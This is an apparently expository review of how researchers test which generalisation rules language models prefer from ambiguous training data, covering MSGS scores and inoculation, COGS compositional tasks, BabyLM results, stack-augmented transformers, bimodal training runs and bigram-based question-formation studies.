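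The auxiliary score $a$ and the test score $t$ can be combined to estimate how much each feature affects the answers. If the errors are evenly split, each score is the share of "yes" answers among sentences with the linguistic feature minus the share among those without it. The surface feature accompanies the linguistic feature in the auxiliary sentences and is absent from it in the test sentences, so

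$$\text{linguistic effect} = \frac{a+t}{2}, \qquad \text{surface effect} = \frac{a-t}{2}$$

Suppose two classifiers both score −0.2 on the test. If one has an auxiliary score of 1, its linguistic effect is 0.4 and its surface effect is 0.6, so it handles the templates and uses both features. If the other has an auxiliary score of 0.2, its linguistic effect is 0 and its surface effect is 0.2. Calling it surface-biased would be misleading, because it hardly responds to either feature in these templates. Warstadt and colleagues report the two scores but don't combine them in this way.

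### Inoculation as a test and as a scale

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced the method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to explain why models do badly on challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose weaknesses. A low score can mean that a model can't capture some phenomenon, or just that its training data didn't cover it. Liu and colleagues trained models on a small amount of the challenge data, and only some of the datasets stopped being difficult.

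*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) sets out how to interpret the results. If the gap between the ordinary and challenge scores closes, the original data were at fault. If nothing changes, the model is probably limited. If the ordinary score falls, the model has overfitted to the added examples. However, an unchanged result isn't enough to show that the model is limited, since it may just need more examples. MSGS can better separate a wrong rule from a missing ability, because a model that resists inoculation but passes the control can evidently learn the feature.

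*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) applies this reasoning to BERT and natural language inference. BERT often wrongly inferred "The banker called the tourists" from "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw". Either BERT didn't represent the necessary syntax, or it did but hadn't learned that the task required it. In the second case, a few examples of one construction should also help with others. Adding such examples raised accuracy on sentences with relative clauses from 33% to 83%, which suggests that BERT already represented much of what it needed. The examples didn't help with some other constructions, and missing representations may explain those failures.

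A model can also improve after inoculation by memorising templates. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced the challenge set behind the banker example, raises this possibility about its own results. The researchers checked for it by withholding some sentence categories from the added training data and testing on those. MSGS has a similar safeguard, because its inoculation sentences use the training templates and its test sentences use different ones.

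Inoculation also lets researchers rank models that all follow the surface rule. Suppose two models score −1 without inoculation, but one switches to the linguistic rule at 0.3% inoculation and the other only at 1%. Warstadt and colleagues would say that the model that switched at the lower rate has the stronger linguistic bias. The scale is coarse, since each rate is about three times the previous one. A score that rises from −1 to 0 shows that the model has stopped relying on the surface rule, but not that it has adopted the linguistic one.

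But with inoculation, the two rules no longer fit the data equally well. At the lowest dose, 0.1%, the surface rule fits 9,990 sentences and the linguistic rule fits all 10,000. The experiment therefore measures how much evidence against the surface rule it takes to change the outcome, rather than which rule a model adopts when both fit equally well.

The amount of evidence a model needs before it abandons the surface rule depends on more than its original preference. At the lowest dose, only ten training examples contradict the rule. Fine-tuning goes through the data five times in batches of 16, so at most 10 of the 625 batches in each pass contain one of these examples. A model that learns quickly from rare examples would need less evidence to switch than a slower one with the same initial preference. A model could also keep the surface rule and memorise the ten exceptions. Warstadt and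 colleagues include these experiments for a separate reason, which is that real training data often contains some evidence against a superficial rule.

### From scores to causes

The table gives the likely interpretation of several patterns of results. Except where the table mentions inoculation, the classifier has trained only on ambiguous sentences, so the inoculation sentences are new to it and can serve as a test. Real scores fall between these values.

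| Control | Inoculation sentences | Auxiliary | Test | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Any | Any | Any | The model can't apply the feature to new sentences, so its preference is unknown |
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | Linguistic rule, or another rule that agrees with it |
| High | −1 | 1 | −1, but 1 after inoculation | Surface rule, because the data contained no evidence against it |
| High | −1 | 1 | −1, even after inoculation | Strong surface preference, possibly with memorised exceptions |
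| High | 1 | −1 | −1 | A template shortcut that gives reversed answers on new templates, such as checking the first verb |
| High | 1 | 1 | −1 | Memorised words in training, with the surface rule as a fallback for new ones |
| High | Any | 1 | About 0 | A mixture of the two rules |
| High | 1 or −1 | About 0 | About 0 | A rule that works only in the training templates |

No row in the table shows the model making a mistake by choosing the surface rule. If the data are fully ambiguous, that choice can't be wrong, which raises the question of what an experimenter can fairly expect a model to learn.

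### A formal condition for a fair task

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, propose a precise test of whether a training set is fair, for tasks that a learner can solve step by step. They represent the solution as a tree. Each branching point, or node, has a function that combines the values below it, and the value at the top is the answer. Their baseline learner is a lookup table that receives the tree and memorises the inputs and output of every function in the training examples. A training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task perfectly.

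The following condition guarantees fairness:

$$\text{for every node } n \text{ and every possible input } i \text{ to } n, \text{ some training example gives } i \text{ to } n$$

In their small example of eight logical sentences, T means true, F means false, "not" reverses a value, and "keep" leaves it unchanged. The arrow means "if … then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

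| Use | Sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T → keep F | F | F |
| Training | T → not F | T | T |
| Training | F → not T | F | T |
| Training | F → keep T | T | T |
| Test | T → not T | F | F |
| Test | T → keep T | T | T |
| Test | F → not F | T | T |
| Test | F → keep F | F | T |

None of the test sentences occurs in training, but every step needed to evaluate them does. For "T → not T", the learner looks up "not T" in the third row and gets F, then looks up "T → F" in the first row and gets F. Without the third row, "not" would have appeared only with F, where it gives T. The training data would then fit "always true" as well as negation, so choosing "always true" would not be an error by the learner.

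Geiger and colleagues used the condition to build a much larger inference task with words such as "every" and "no". Four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54% on three equally common labels, although one had reached 98% on the training data. Two networks designed to follow the tree scored 80% and 90%. The lookup learner solved the task perfectly, so the networks' errors weren't due to missing information.

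This conclusion depends on the lookup learner being given the tree in advance. The data are therefore sufficient for a learner that starts with the problem already divided into steps. The neural networks were also trained with labels for the intermediate steps, and Geiger and colleagues would not consider the task fair without those labels.

An ambiguous MSGS task is deliberately unfair by this standard. Even some of the controls would be unfair to a lookup learner, which would have no entry for a new verb such as "wrote". Those controls are reasonable tests only because pretraining can supply what the fine-tuning data leaves out.

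### An easy COGS task and a hard one

The distinction matters for COGS, the test of translating sentences into formulas. Kim and Linzen found that new structures were harder than familiar words in new roles. In one of the easier tasks, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in the test. In one of the hardest, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are only objects in training and are subjects in the test.

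Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue that this difference is fundamental and the hard task is not well-posed. "The hedgehog" has the same form of meaning as "the cat", so using it in a new role requires no new step. "The cake on the plate" has a more complex form, and no training sentence shows how to combine that form with the role of subject. A learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases are always objects, just as some languages allow certain constructions in only one position.

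*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) summarises three results behind this argument. The easy task becomes harder when the test word no longer behaves like other words of its class. The hard task becomes easier when training includes some of the test sentences. Pretrained models, which have seen such phrases as subjects in ordinary text, have no trouble with the hard task. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that these particular structural tasks are harder than these particular word tasks. That is a fair objection to calling the task ill-posed, but the results still suggest that the original failures came from missing evidence and not from an inability to process the phrases.

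Part of the difficulty comes from how COGS writes its formulas, not from English. COGS numbers the objects in a formula by word position, counting from zero, so a cake mentioned as the second word becomes x₁. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) points out that phrases like "the cake on the plate" therefore have only fairly high numbers in training. The part of the formula that describes "on the plate" also never comes first in training among the statements joined with "AND". In the test, a correct formula needs both a low number and that part in first place, and none of the models' answers put it there.

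To break these patterns, Wu and colleagues moved some objects in the training data to the front of the sentence and added filler words such as "um", which shift the numbering but not the meaning. The accuracy of a Transformer, the type of network used in RoBERTa and T5, rose from 0% to 20.5%. Format also affected the easier tasks. In one of them, deleting a redundant prefix from every variable raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. A control task with the same output format might not reveal such problems, because they arise only when the test requires a new combination of symbols.

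Adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training data seemed to help even more. Wu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 24.7%, or 82.7% when the formulas marked these phrases in the same way as "on the plate". In the second version, though, "painting" works like another preposition and appears in subjects, so the training data contains nearly the same structure as the test.

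Moisio and colleagues also doubt that word positions explain the smaller gain. When they repeated that experiment, accuracy was 32.0% with the new phrases in both subjects and objects, but 0.2% with the phrases only in subjects, even though this would have supplied the missing positions. They propose instead that a network must be trained on several kinds of noun phrase in the same roles before it treats them as interchangeable. To test this, they gradually added more kinds, using a slightly different output format.

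| Added to the training data (each row includes those above) | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The new tenses add no new kinds of noun phrase, and their small effect is within the variation between runs. That variation is large, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points, but the overall trend is clear. Enlarging the original dataset to the same size without adding variety made no difference.

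The training data never included the tested combination, so the task was still unfair under Geiger and colleagues' condition even when the networks mostly solved it. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the condition is sufficient for a reasonable test but not necessary. They also note that the 2019 paper is unclear on this, since it calls the condition sufficient in one place and a minimal requirement in another.

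### People also go beyond the evidence

*Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* (Kim and Smolensky, 2024) tested how people handle the same kind of gap. English speakers watched short videos of shapes hitting each other and learned to describe them in a language with eight invented words. In the 20 training scenes, the language's one adjective, meaning "blue", modified only grammatical objects. The test included scenes with a blue subject.

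Kim and Smolensky analysed only the answers of the 26 participants, out of 68, who correctly described all five repeated training scenes, much as MSGS keeps only models that pass the controls. These learners put the adjective on the subject, as the scene required, in 88% of their answers. English may have helped, since it allows "blue" on any noun. In a second experiment, the adjective meant that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision, which English can't express in this way for a subject. The 55 successful learners still put the adjective on the subject in 68% of their answers.

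Kim and Smolensky use these results to defend the hard COGS task. People generalise even though the data fit more than one rule, so it is reasonable to ask whether models generalise the same way. Their experiment used adjectives because phrases like "on the plate" were too hard to teach in the time available, so the human evidence for the exact COGS task is indirect.

Still, an experiment of this kind measures which rule learners prefer, not what they are able to do. Seven of the 55 learners in the second experiment never put the adjective on a subject. They could have typed it there, but had settled on another rule that fitted everything they had seen. A model that fails the hard COGS task may have done the same. Its failure matters to anyone who wants models to generalise as people do, but to claim that the model cannot handle the structure, researchers need a control in which the training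 data include that structure in the subject position.

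## What models did on these tests

### BERT in 2020

Warstadt and Bowman tested BERT-Large, a 2018 model trained on over three billion words of English. For each grammatical phenomenon, they fine-tuned it 20 times on the same 10,000 sentences, changing only the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

| Task | Pair accuracy over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Question formation | Above 99% in every run |
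| Reflexive pronouns | Median above 92%, best above 99%, some runs near 50% |
| Tense of the embedded verb | Median above 99%, two runs between 75% and 90% |

Random guessing would give 25%. In a fourth task, on words like "any", BERT did not follow the expected grammatical rule.

The tense task is less natural than the other two, but it's probably the most informative. The label depends on whether the verb in the relative clause is in the past tense. In training, that verb comes first, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady" (label 1) and "The critic who sings arias praised a lady" (label 0). In the test, it comes last, as in "The critic praised a lady who sang arias". The first verb is "praised" in both sentences of a test pair, so a classifier that checks the first verb would give both label 1 and have a pair accuracy of 0%.

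For questions and reflexives, the labels mark which sentences are acceptable. BERT may have learned this distinction during pretraining, so the classifier could reuse that knowledge without forming a new rule. There is no reason to expect that pretraining taught BERT to sort sentences by the tense of an embedded verb, so Warstadt and Bowman consider this task a better test of how it forms new generalisations.

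They wanted to know whether BERT's preference for structural rules came from pretraining, but they did not test a BERT without pretraining. Instead, they relied on the 2018 experiments by McCoy and colleagues, in which five of six types of network without such pretraining preferred the linear rule. Those networks had a different design and task, so the comparison is only suggestive. MSGS tested this directly by varying the amount of pretraining.

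### How much text RoBERTa needed

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve of the thirteen RoBERTa models themselves, using text from Wikipedia and self-published books. They trained on four amounts of text and kept the three best word predictors for each, chosen from 25 candidates for each of the three smaller amounts and 10 for the largest. The thirteenth was RoBERTa-base, the public model from 2019, pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

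Each model went through nine control tasks and through twenty ambiguous tasks at four levels of inoculation, all at three learning rates. The number of fine-tuning runs was therefore

$$13 \times 3 \times (9 + 20 \times 4) = 3{,}471$$

The next table shows how much inoculation it took before the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule, over all twenty tasks.

| Pretraining text | Models | Inoculation at the changeover |
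|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 3 | Not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million words | 3 | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | 3 | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | 3 | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | 1 | Already under way at 0% |

For models pretrained on a billion words, 10 to 30 disambiguating sentences out of 10,000 were enough to start a shift from the surface rule to the linguistic rule. Without any such sentences, only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Yet most models with far less pretraining passed most of the controls. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining and learns to prefer them much later.

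Which rule the models followed depended heavily on the competing surface feature. When that feature was sentence length, most models followed the linguistic rule even without inoculation. They had a strong bias towards title case over the linguistic features, and a weaker one towards the features involving "the". When irregular verbs competed with title case, RoBERTa-base needed ten disambiguating sentences to follow the linguistic rule, while the models trained on 100 million and a billion words needed a hundred. The models trained on a million words eventually stopped following the title-case rule but never followed the linguistic one.

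The evidence for the trend up to a billion words comes from several models and looks strong. The evidence for the last step, from a billion to 30 billion, comes from RoBERTa-base alone. A different team trained that model, and its training text also included news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its stronger linguistic preference. Its three runs on each task differed in learning rate, and all started from the same pretrained network. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold between a billion and 30 billion words below which pretraining helps little with most applications, and that this might explain why early language models were not more useful, but one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

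### The BabyLM scores of 2023

Three years later, the BabyLM results seemed to contradict this trend. The organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, reported an MSGS score of 0.26 for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 pretrained on two trillion tokens, and 0.24 for RoBERTa-base. Two competition entries did much better with only 100 million words, with ELC-BERT scoring 0.47 and Contextualizer 0.58.

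These headline figures are different from the linguistic bias scores in the 2020 paper. The competition used eleven MSGS tasks, five of them controls (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023, *Mini Minds*), and the headline score seems to be the average of all eleven. The organisers don't say so explicitly, but the arithmetic fits. Llama 2 averaged −0.24 on the six ambiguous tasks, so it would need to average nearly 0.9 on the controls to reach 0.26 overall, and control scores are usually about that high. The same calculation gives control averages between 0.9 and 1 for the other three models.

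Llama 2's headline score of 0.26 looks like a mild preference for grammar, but on balance the model preferred the surface features. The table separates the six ambiguous tasks, none of which included inoculation.

| Linguistic feature | Surface feature | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eager" or "likely" structure | Contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
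| "Eager" or "likely" structure | "The" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in "-ing" | "The" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective | Contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective | "The" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average of the six | | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
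| Headline score | | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The four models rank the same without the controls, so the controls don't explain why the small models scored higher, but the choice of tasks explains part of it. ELC-BERT's whole lead over Llama 2 comes from the two main-verb tasks. On the other four, Llama 2 averages about 0.06 and ELC-BERT about −0.26. The selection also leaves out sentence length, which most of the 2020 models ignored, and title case, which they strongly preferred. A different six tasks could easily have produced a different ranking.

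### What happened when the runs were repeated

The competition table gives one score per task for each model, and a single run can change the average substantially. If a classifier switches from −1 to 1 on one task, the average of the six rises by 0.33 and the headline score by 0.18. These scores can be unstable. With the main verb as the linguistic feature, BootBERT, the runner-up to ELC-BERT in its track, scored −0.99 when the surface feature was "contains 'the'" and 0.96 when it was "'the' comes before 'a'".

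In *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, Samuel (2023) fine-tuned BootBERT 15 times on each task, using five random starting points for each of three learning rates, and averaged the scores. In *Not all layers are equally as important*, Charpentier and Samuel (2023) also report averages over several runs for ELC-BERT, in which each layer of the network learns how much to take from every earlier layer. The table compares these averages with the competition scores on the same six tasks. OPT is one of the organisers' baseline models.

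| Model | Pretraining text | Competition score | Average of repeated runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.5 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | −0.22 | −0.68 | 0.13 |
| OPT | 100 million words | −0.39 | −0.44 | 0.1 |
| ELC-BERT (small) | 10 million words | −0.01 | −0.45 | 0.2 |
| OPT | 10 million words | −0.45 | −0.64 | 0.1 |

All five averages are lower than the competition scores. The three entries fell by 0.36 to 0.46, and the two baselines by 0.05 and 0.19. The entries' larger drops would be expected if their competition scores were partly due to selection. Teams submitted 162 models, and the top scorers among that many tend to include some lucky runs.

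Teams could also choose their own fine-tuning settings, and Samuel points out that the competition used the same data for validation (comparing settings) and for the final test. On most benchmarks this makes scores somewhat too high. The problem is worse in an ambiguous-training experiment, because the disambiguating labels follow the linguistic rule. A team that keeps the learning rate with the best validation score is using information that was deliberately left out of the training data. The published results don't show how many teams did this. The organisers revealed only two weeks before the results deadline that MSGS was part of the evaluation, which left little time to adapt the pretraining but plenty to try several learning rates.

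Over repeated runs, ELC-BERT averaged −0.26, about the same as Llama 2's single result of −0.24. Charpentier and Samuel still find that ELC-BERT does better than LTG-BERT, the model they built it from, which averaged −0.42. Their significance test supports the difference, but ELC-BERT's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the test does little to predict the result of any one run. Contextualizer's 0.24 is the best result on the six tasks, but it would need to be repeated in the same way before anyone could rely on it.

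ELC-BERT and Contextualizer had much less varied text than RoBERTa-base, but they reused it many times during training. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words over 450 times, or about 45 billion words counting repeats, and the organisers estimate that it trained on about as many samples as BERT. Contextualizer's developers recombined passages from the same 100 million words 40 times, which gave it as many training samples as a corpus of four billion words.

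More pretraining still goes with higher scores when the models compared are more similar. The organisers' version of RoBERTa, pretrained on 100 million words, averaged −0.66 over repeated runs, while the public version has −0.37 in the competition table. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) measured −0.10 for BERT-base and between −0.37 and −0.57 for eight models of their own, pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia. Some of the eight had access to a paraphrase of each passage during pretraining, to reduce their need to memorise facts. The paraphrases raised the largest model's score from −0.47 to −0.37 and made almost no difference to the smallest model's. All these averages are negative, which fits the 2020 finding that models need a great deal of text to develop a consistent linguistic preference.

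### Question formation with stack memory

More recent work on question formation has mostly used small networks without pretraining. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack to several kinds of network. A stack is a memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible, which suits nested clauses because the last one to open is the first to close. Their stacks allow items to be partly added or removed, so the network can learn when to do each through ordinary training. A simple stack blends these actions into one state, while a nondeterministic stack tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, and therefore many possible analyses of the sentence.

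The table shows the average probability that transformers with about 200,000 parameters produce the output each rule predicts for the withheld questions. The columns for the hierarchical rule also show the standard deviation over five runs.

| Network | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% ± 1 | 11% | 65% ± 25 |
| One simple stack layer | 4% ± 4 | 20% | 33% ± 21 |
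| Two simple stack layers | 16% ± 18 | 22% | 70% ± 8 |
| One nondeterministic stack layer | 32% ± 19 | 2% | 73% ± 15 |
| Two nondeterministic stack layers | 19% ± 22 | 7% | 86% ± 17 |

The ordinary transformer usually started the question with the right auxiliary but almost never finished it correctly. When its whole output matched one of the two rules, it nearly always matched the linear one. Earlier studies mostly scored the first word, so their high scores don't show that the models produced well-formed questions. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues reached 99% on that measure with networks they gave correct syntax trees. Later researchers reached between 75% and 92% with ordinary transformers by continuing to train them long after their scores on familiar sentence types had stopped improving.

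The stacks helped more on some tasks than on others. When the networks had to put verbs into the present tense, all of them followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. The linear rule makes a verb agree with the nearest noun before it. The best stack network followed the hierarchical rule 48% of the time, compared with 15% for the network without a stack. On German questions, the ordinary transformer already put the right verb first 87% of the time, and the stack networks did so at least 98% of the time.

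Pretraining also helps with question formation. DuSell and Cotterell list results from 2022 for four pretrained models on a version of the task that uses "have". BART put the right auxiliary first in 96% of the questions and T5 in 87%. Multilingual T5 reached 99%, but multilingual BART reached only 59%. The pretraining data included many real English questions, so the results don't show what the models could have learned from the ambiguous examples alone.

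### Runs that split into two groups

In DuSell and Cotterell's test of turning active sentences into passives, the network with one nondeterministic stack layer moved the right noun 61% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 46 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0% and 100% that average 61%. Most of the runs must therefore have scored near 0% or near 100%, so the average does not describe a typical run.

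Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this pattern by training small transformers on question formation, with 80 random starting points for each setting. The training questions always fitted both rules. They varied the share of the other training sentences that had a relative clause on the subject. Sentences of this kind push networks towards the hierarchical rule.

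When these sentences made up 10% of the mixture, average accuracy on the withheld questions rose from near zero to about 80%. Some runs scored about 0%, which means they followed the linear rule, and others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when every sentence in the mixture was the helpful kind, some runs followed the linear rule.

Results also varied with network size. Three-layer runs clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer runs reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule consistently, but which rule depended on the random starting point.

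A small example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose that researchers train two networks ten times each:

| Network | Ten runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | All ten score 70% | 70% |
| B | Seven score 100%, three score 0% | 70% |

Every training run of network A produces a model that gets 30% of the questions wrong, which matches the average. No run of network B matches the average, because each produces a model that is either always right or always wrong, and a short test will show which. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks resemble A, and their six-layer networks resemble B.

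Averages and single runs can also mislead researchers about how suddenly an ability appears. Suppose network B succeeds in seven runs out of ten and a smaller version succeeds in three. A researcher who trains each version once could easily see a jump from 0% to 100%, although the chance of success rose only from 30% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues argue that many of the abrupt improvements reported for larger language models arise this way. The changeovers in MSGS could have a similar explanation, but three pretrained models for each amount of text are too few to tell.

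The split could come from the scoring, since a small change in a network's output probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which rises continuously as the network assigns the correct output a lower probability. The runs still formed separate groups, and a statistical test comparing the distribution with the closest single-peaked one confirmed this.

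Runs of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from 2024, split in a similar way. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice questions, some runs of the model with half a billion parameters never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above that level. This shows that runs of pretrained models can split too, but the task tests answer format more than grammar, and resetting two layers is a rough substitute for a new pretraining run.

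### How many runs are enough

If a share $p$ of runs follows the linear rule, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, as in network B, the chance that every run succeeds is 70% for one run, 34% for three and 17% for five. Such a network can therefore get a perfect score on five runs. With 20 runs, the chance of this falls below 0.1%.

All 20 of Warstadt and Bowman's runs on question formation succeeded. By the same formula, this would happen less than 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above about 14%. The calculation applies only to new fine-tuning runs on the same pretrained BERT. If they had pretrained BERT again from another random starting point, all 20 runs might have behaved differently. MSGS covers this kind of variation a little better, with three pretrained models for each amount of text up to a billion words, but only one for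 30 billion.

### Current large models

Llama 2, from 2023, is the largest model in any of these MSGS experiments. None of the studies fine-tuned a leading model from 2025 or 2026 on ambiguous data, so they leave open whether the linguistic preference that grew between a million and 30 billion words keeps growing over trillions of words. Llama 2's average score of −0.24 suggests that it may not, but that is one model with one score per task, and its design differs from RoBERTa's.

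Instead of fine-tuning current models, researchers could put labelled ambiguous sentences in the prompt and ask the models to label disambiguating sentences. The BabyLM organisers tried prompting their small baseline models on MSGS and a set of language-understanding tasks, but the results were often no better than chance, so they chose fine-tuning. Larger models are much better at learning from examples in a prompt. DuSell and Cotterell cite a 2024 study of syntax by Mueller, Webson and colleagues whose title states its conclusion, *In-context learning generalizes, but not always robustly*.

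A prompted version of the experiment would still need the controls. It would also need to vary the choice and order of the examples, which could affect the outcome much as the random starting point does in training. High scores on ordinary grammar tests, such as GPT-5.4's on PoSH-Bench, can't replace such an experiment, because they show that a model can tell a grammatical question from an ungrammatical one but not which rule it would adopt from examples that fit two rules.

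## Rival rules the test cannot exclude

A perfect linguistic bias score excludes the surface rule and any other rule that differs from the linguistic one on at least one test sentence. It cannot exclude rules that match the linguistic one on the whole test, and there are always many of these. If a test omits just 20 of the sentences a classifier might receive, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label those 20, all compatible with a perfect score. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

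Even a thousand more sentences from the same templates cannot exclude a rival rule that gives the right answer for that kind of sentence.

Most of the million labellings are arbitrary, and a model is unlikely to learn them. A rival rule matters if it is simple enough for a model to learn and mislabels sentences that people care about.

### An example about feelings

The eight sentences of the sample paradigm also fit a rival rule of answering 1 if the sentence's only "-ing" verb expresses an attitude or emotion.

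| Domain | "-ing" verb in sentences labelled 1 | "-ing" verb in sentences labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In | hating | destroying |
| Out | impressing | building |

A classifier that followed this rule would score 1 on the training, inoculation, auxiliary and test sentences, as would one that had found the main verb. The test has new templates and verbs, but "impress" resembles "hate" in meaning, and RoBERTa could have learned that resemblance in pretraining.

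The overlap arises at least partly because verbs that take a "that" clause often describe thoughts or feelings, and reports tend to affect what people think. The clauses inside these sentences describe physical actions.

This is an illustration, not a finding about MSGS. Some of its other templates use relative clauses, where the same kinds of verb can appear in either position. In "Cats who eat mice are purring" and "Cats who are eating mice purr", neither "-ing" verb expresses an attitude, so the rule answers 0 both times and gets one sentence wrong. Researchers who wanted to be certain could add pairs on which the two rules conflict:

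- "The men who hated the noise were destroying the vase" has the label 1, but the attitude rule gives 0.
- "The men who were hating the noise destroyed the vase" has the label 0, but the attitude rule gives 1.

Warstadt and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about which specific linguistic features RoBERTa favours, because MSGS covers only a small part of the possible features.

### A third rule for "any"

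In their experiment on words like "any", which usually need a negation, Warstadt and Bowman found evidence of a rule they had not planned for. The grammatical rule is roughly that the negation must apply to the part of the sentence that contains "any". The linear rival they planned for requires only that the negation come earlier in the sentence. Both rules fit the training pair, but six of the 20 BERT runs sorted the test pairs in a way that matched neither.

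| Use | Sentence | Grammatical rule | Negation comes before "any" | What six runs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test | Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These runs gave the label 1 to sentences with "any" near the end. Those sentences also have "any" in the main clause, so the runs may have followed either a linear rule or a structural one. Testing "Kids won't get any dogs that saw the cats" and "Kids won't get the dogs that saw any cats" would distinguish the two rules, since only the first has "any" in the main clause and only the second has it near the end.

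The six runs would have a linguistic bias score of about −1. In MSGS, that would count as a systematic surface bias, even though the learned rule might refer to phrase structure. A low score can therefore be as ambiguous as a high one.

Warstadt and Bowman note that, in experiments on reading times and brain responses, sentences like the last one in the table can seem acceptable to human readers. BERT's failure to follow the grammatical rule is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a preference people have.

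### Word pairs that looked like grammar

Warstadt and Bowman anticipated one rival rule in their question task. In the printed examples, acceptable questions contain "who is" and unacceptable ones contain "who going", so a classifier could just look for "who" next to an auxiliary. To prevent this, they included acceptable questions such as "Has the man who went seen the cat?" This was sensible because "who is" had already produced one misleading result.

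Reali and Christiansen argued in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005) that simple statistics of the speech children hear are enough to tell correct questions from incorrect ones, even without examples of the critical type. One of their models used only the frequencies of single words and of pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 10,705 utterances addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old, then tested it on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?". It chose the grammatical sentence in 96 of them.

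Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment and got 87%. They then traced where the successes came from. One test pair was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The two sentences differ in only three word pairs each:

- **Grammatical:** "who is", "is crying", "crying hurt"
- **Ungrammatical:** "who crying", "crying is", "is hurt"

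When a word pair had not occurred in training, the model used the frequency of its second word. "Is crying" and "who crying" were both new and have the same second word, so they cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The comparison therefore depended on "who is" and "crying is". Only "who is" had occurred in training, which made it about 19 times as probable.

Every grammatical sentence in this test contained "who is" or "that is", and Kam and colleagues attribute 80 of the 87 successes to these two word pairs. In the training data, "who is" came from questions like "Who is in there?" and "that is" from sentences like "That is a rose", and neither pair ever came from a relative clause.

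They then changed the materials so that this cue no longer helped. The Dutch test had 40 pairs, and each of the others had 100.

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence type | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| "Who" and "that" in relative clauses treated as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "The" in place of "who" and "that" in relative clauses | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
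| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that move a main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The model did better on the wagon questions than Kam and colleagues acknowledge. It was right on 35 of the 50 pairs it decided, more than guessing would usually give, so it probably had some useful cues. But it was undecided on the other 50 pairs and at chance on the questions with "does", so it hadn't learned how English forms questions in general.

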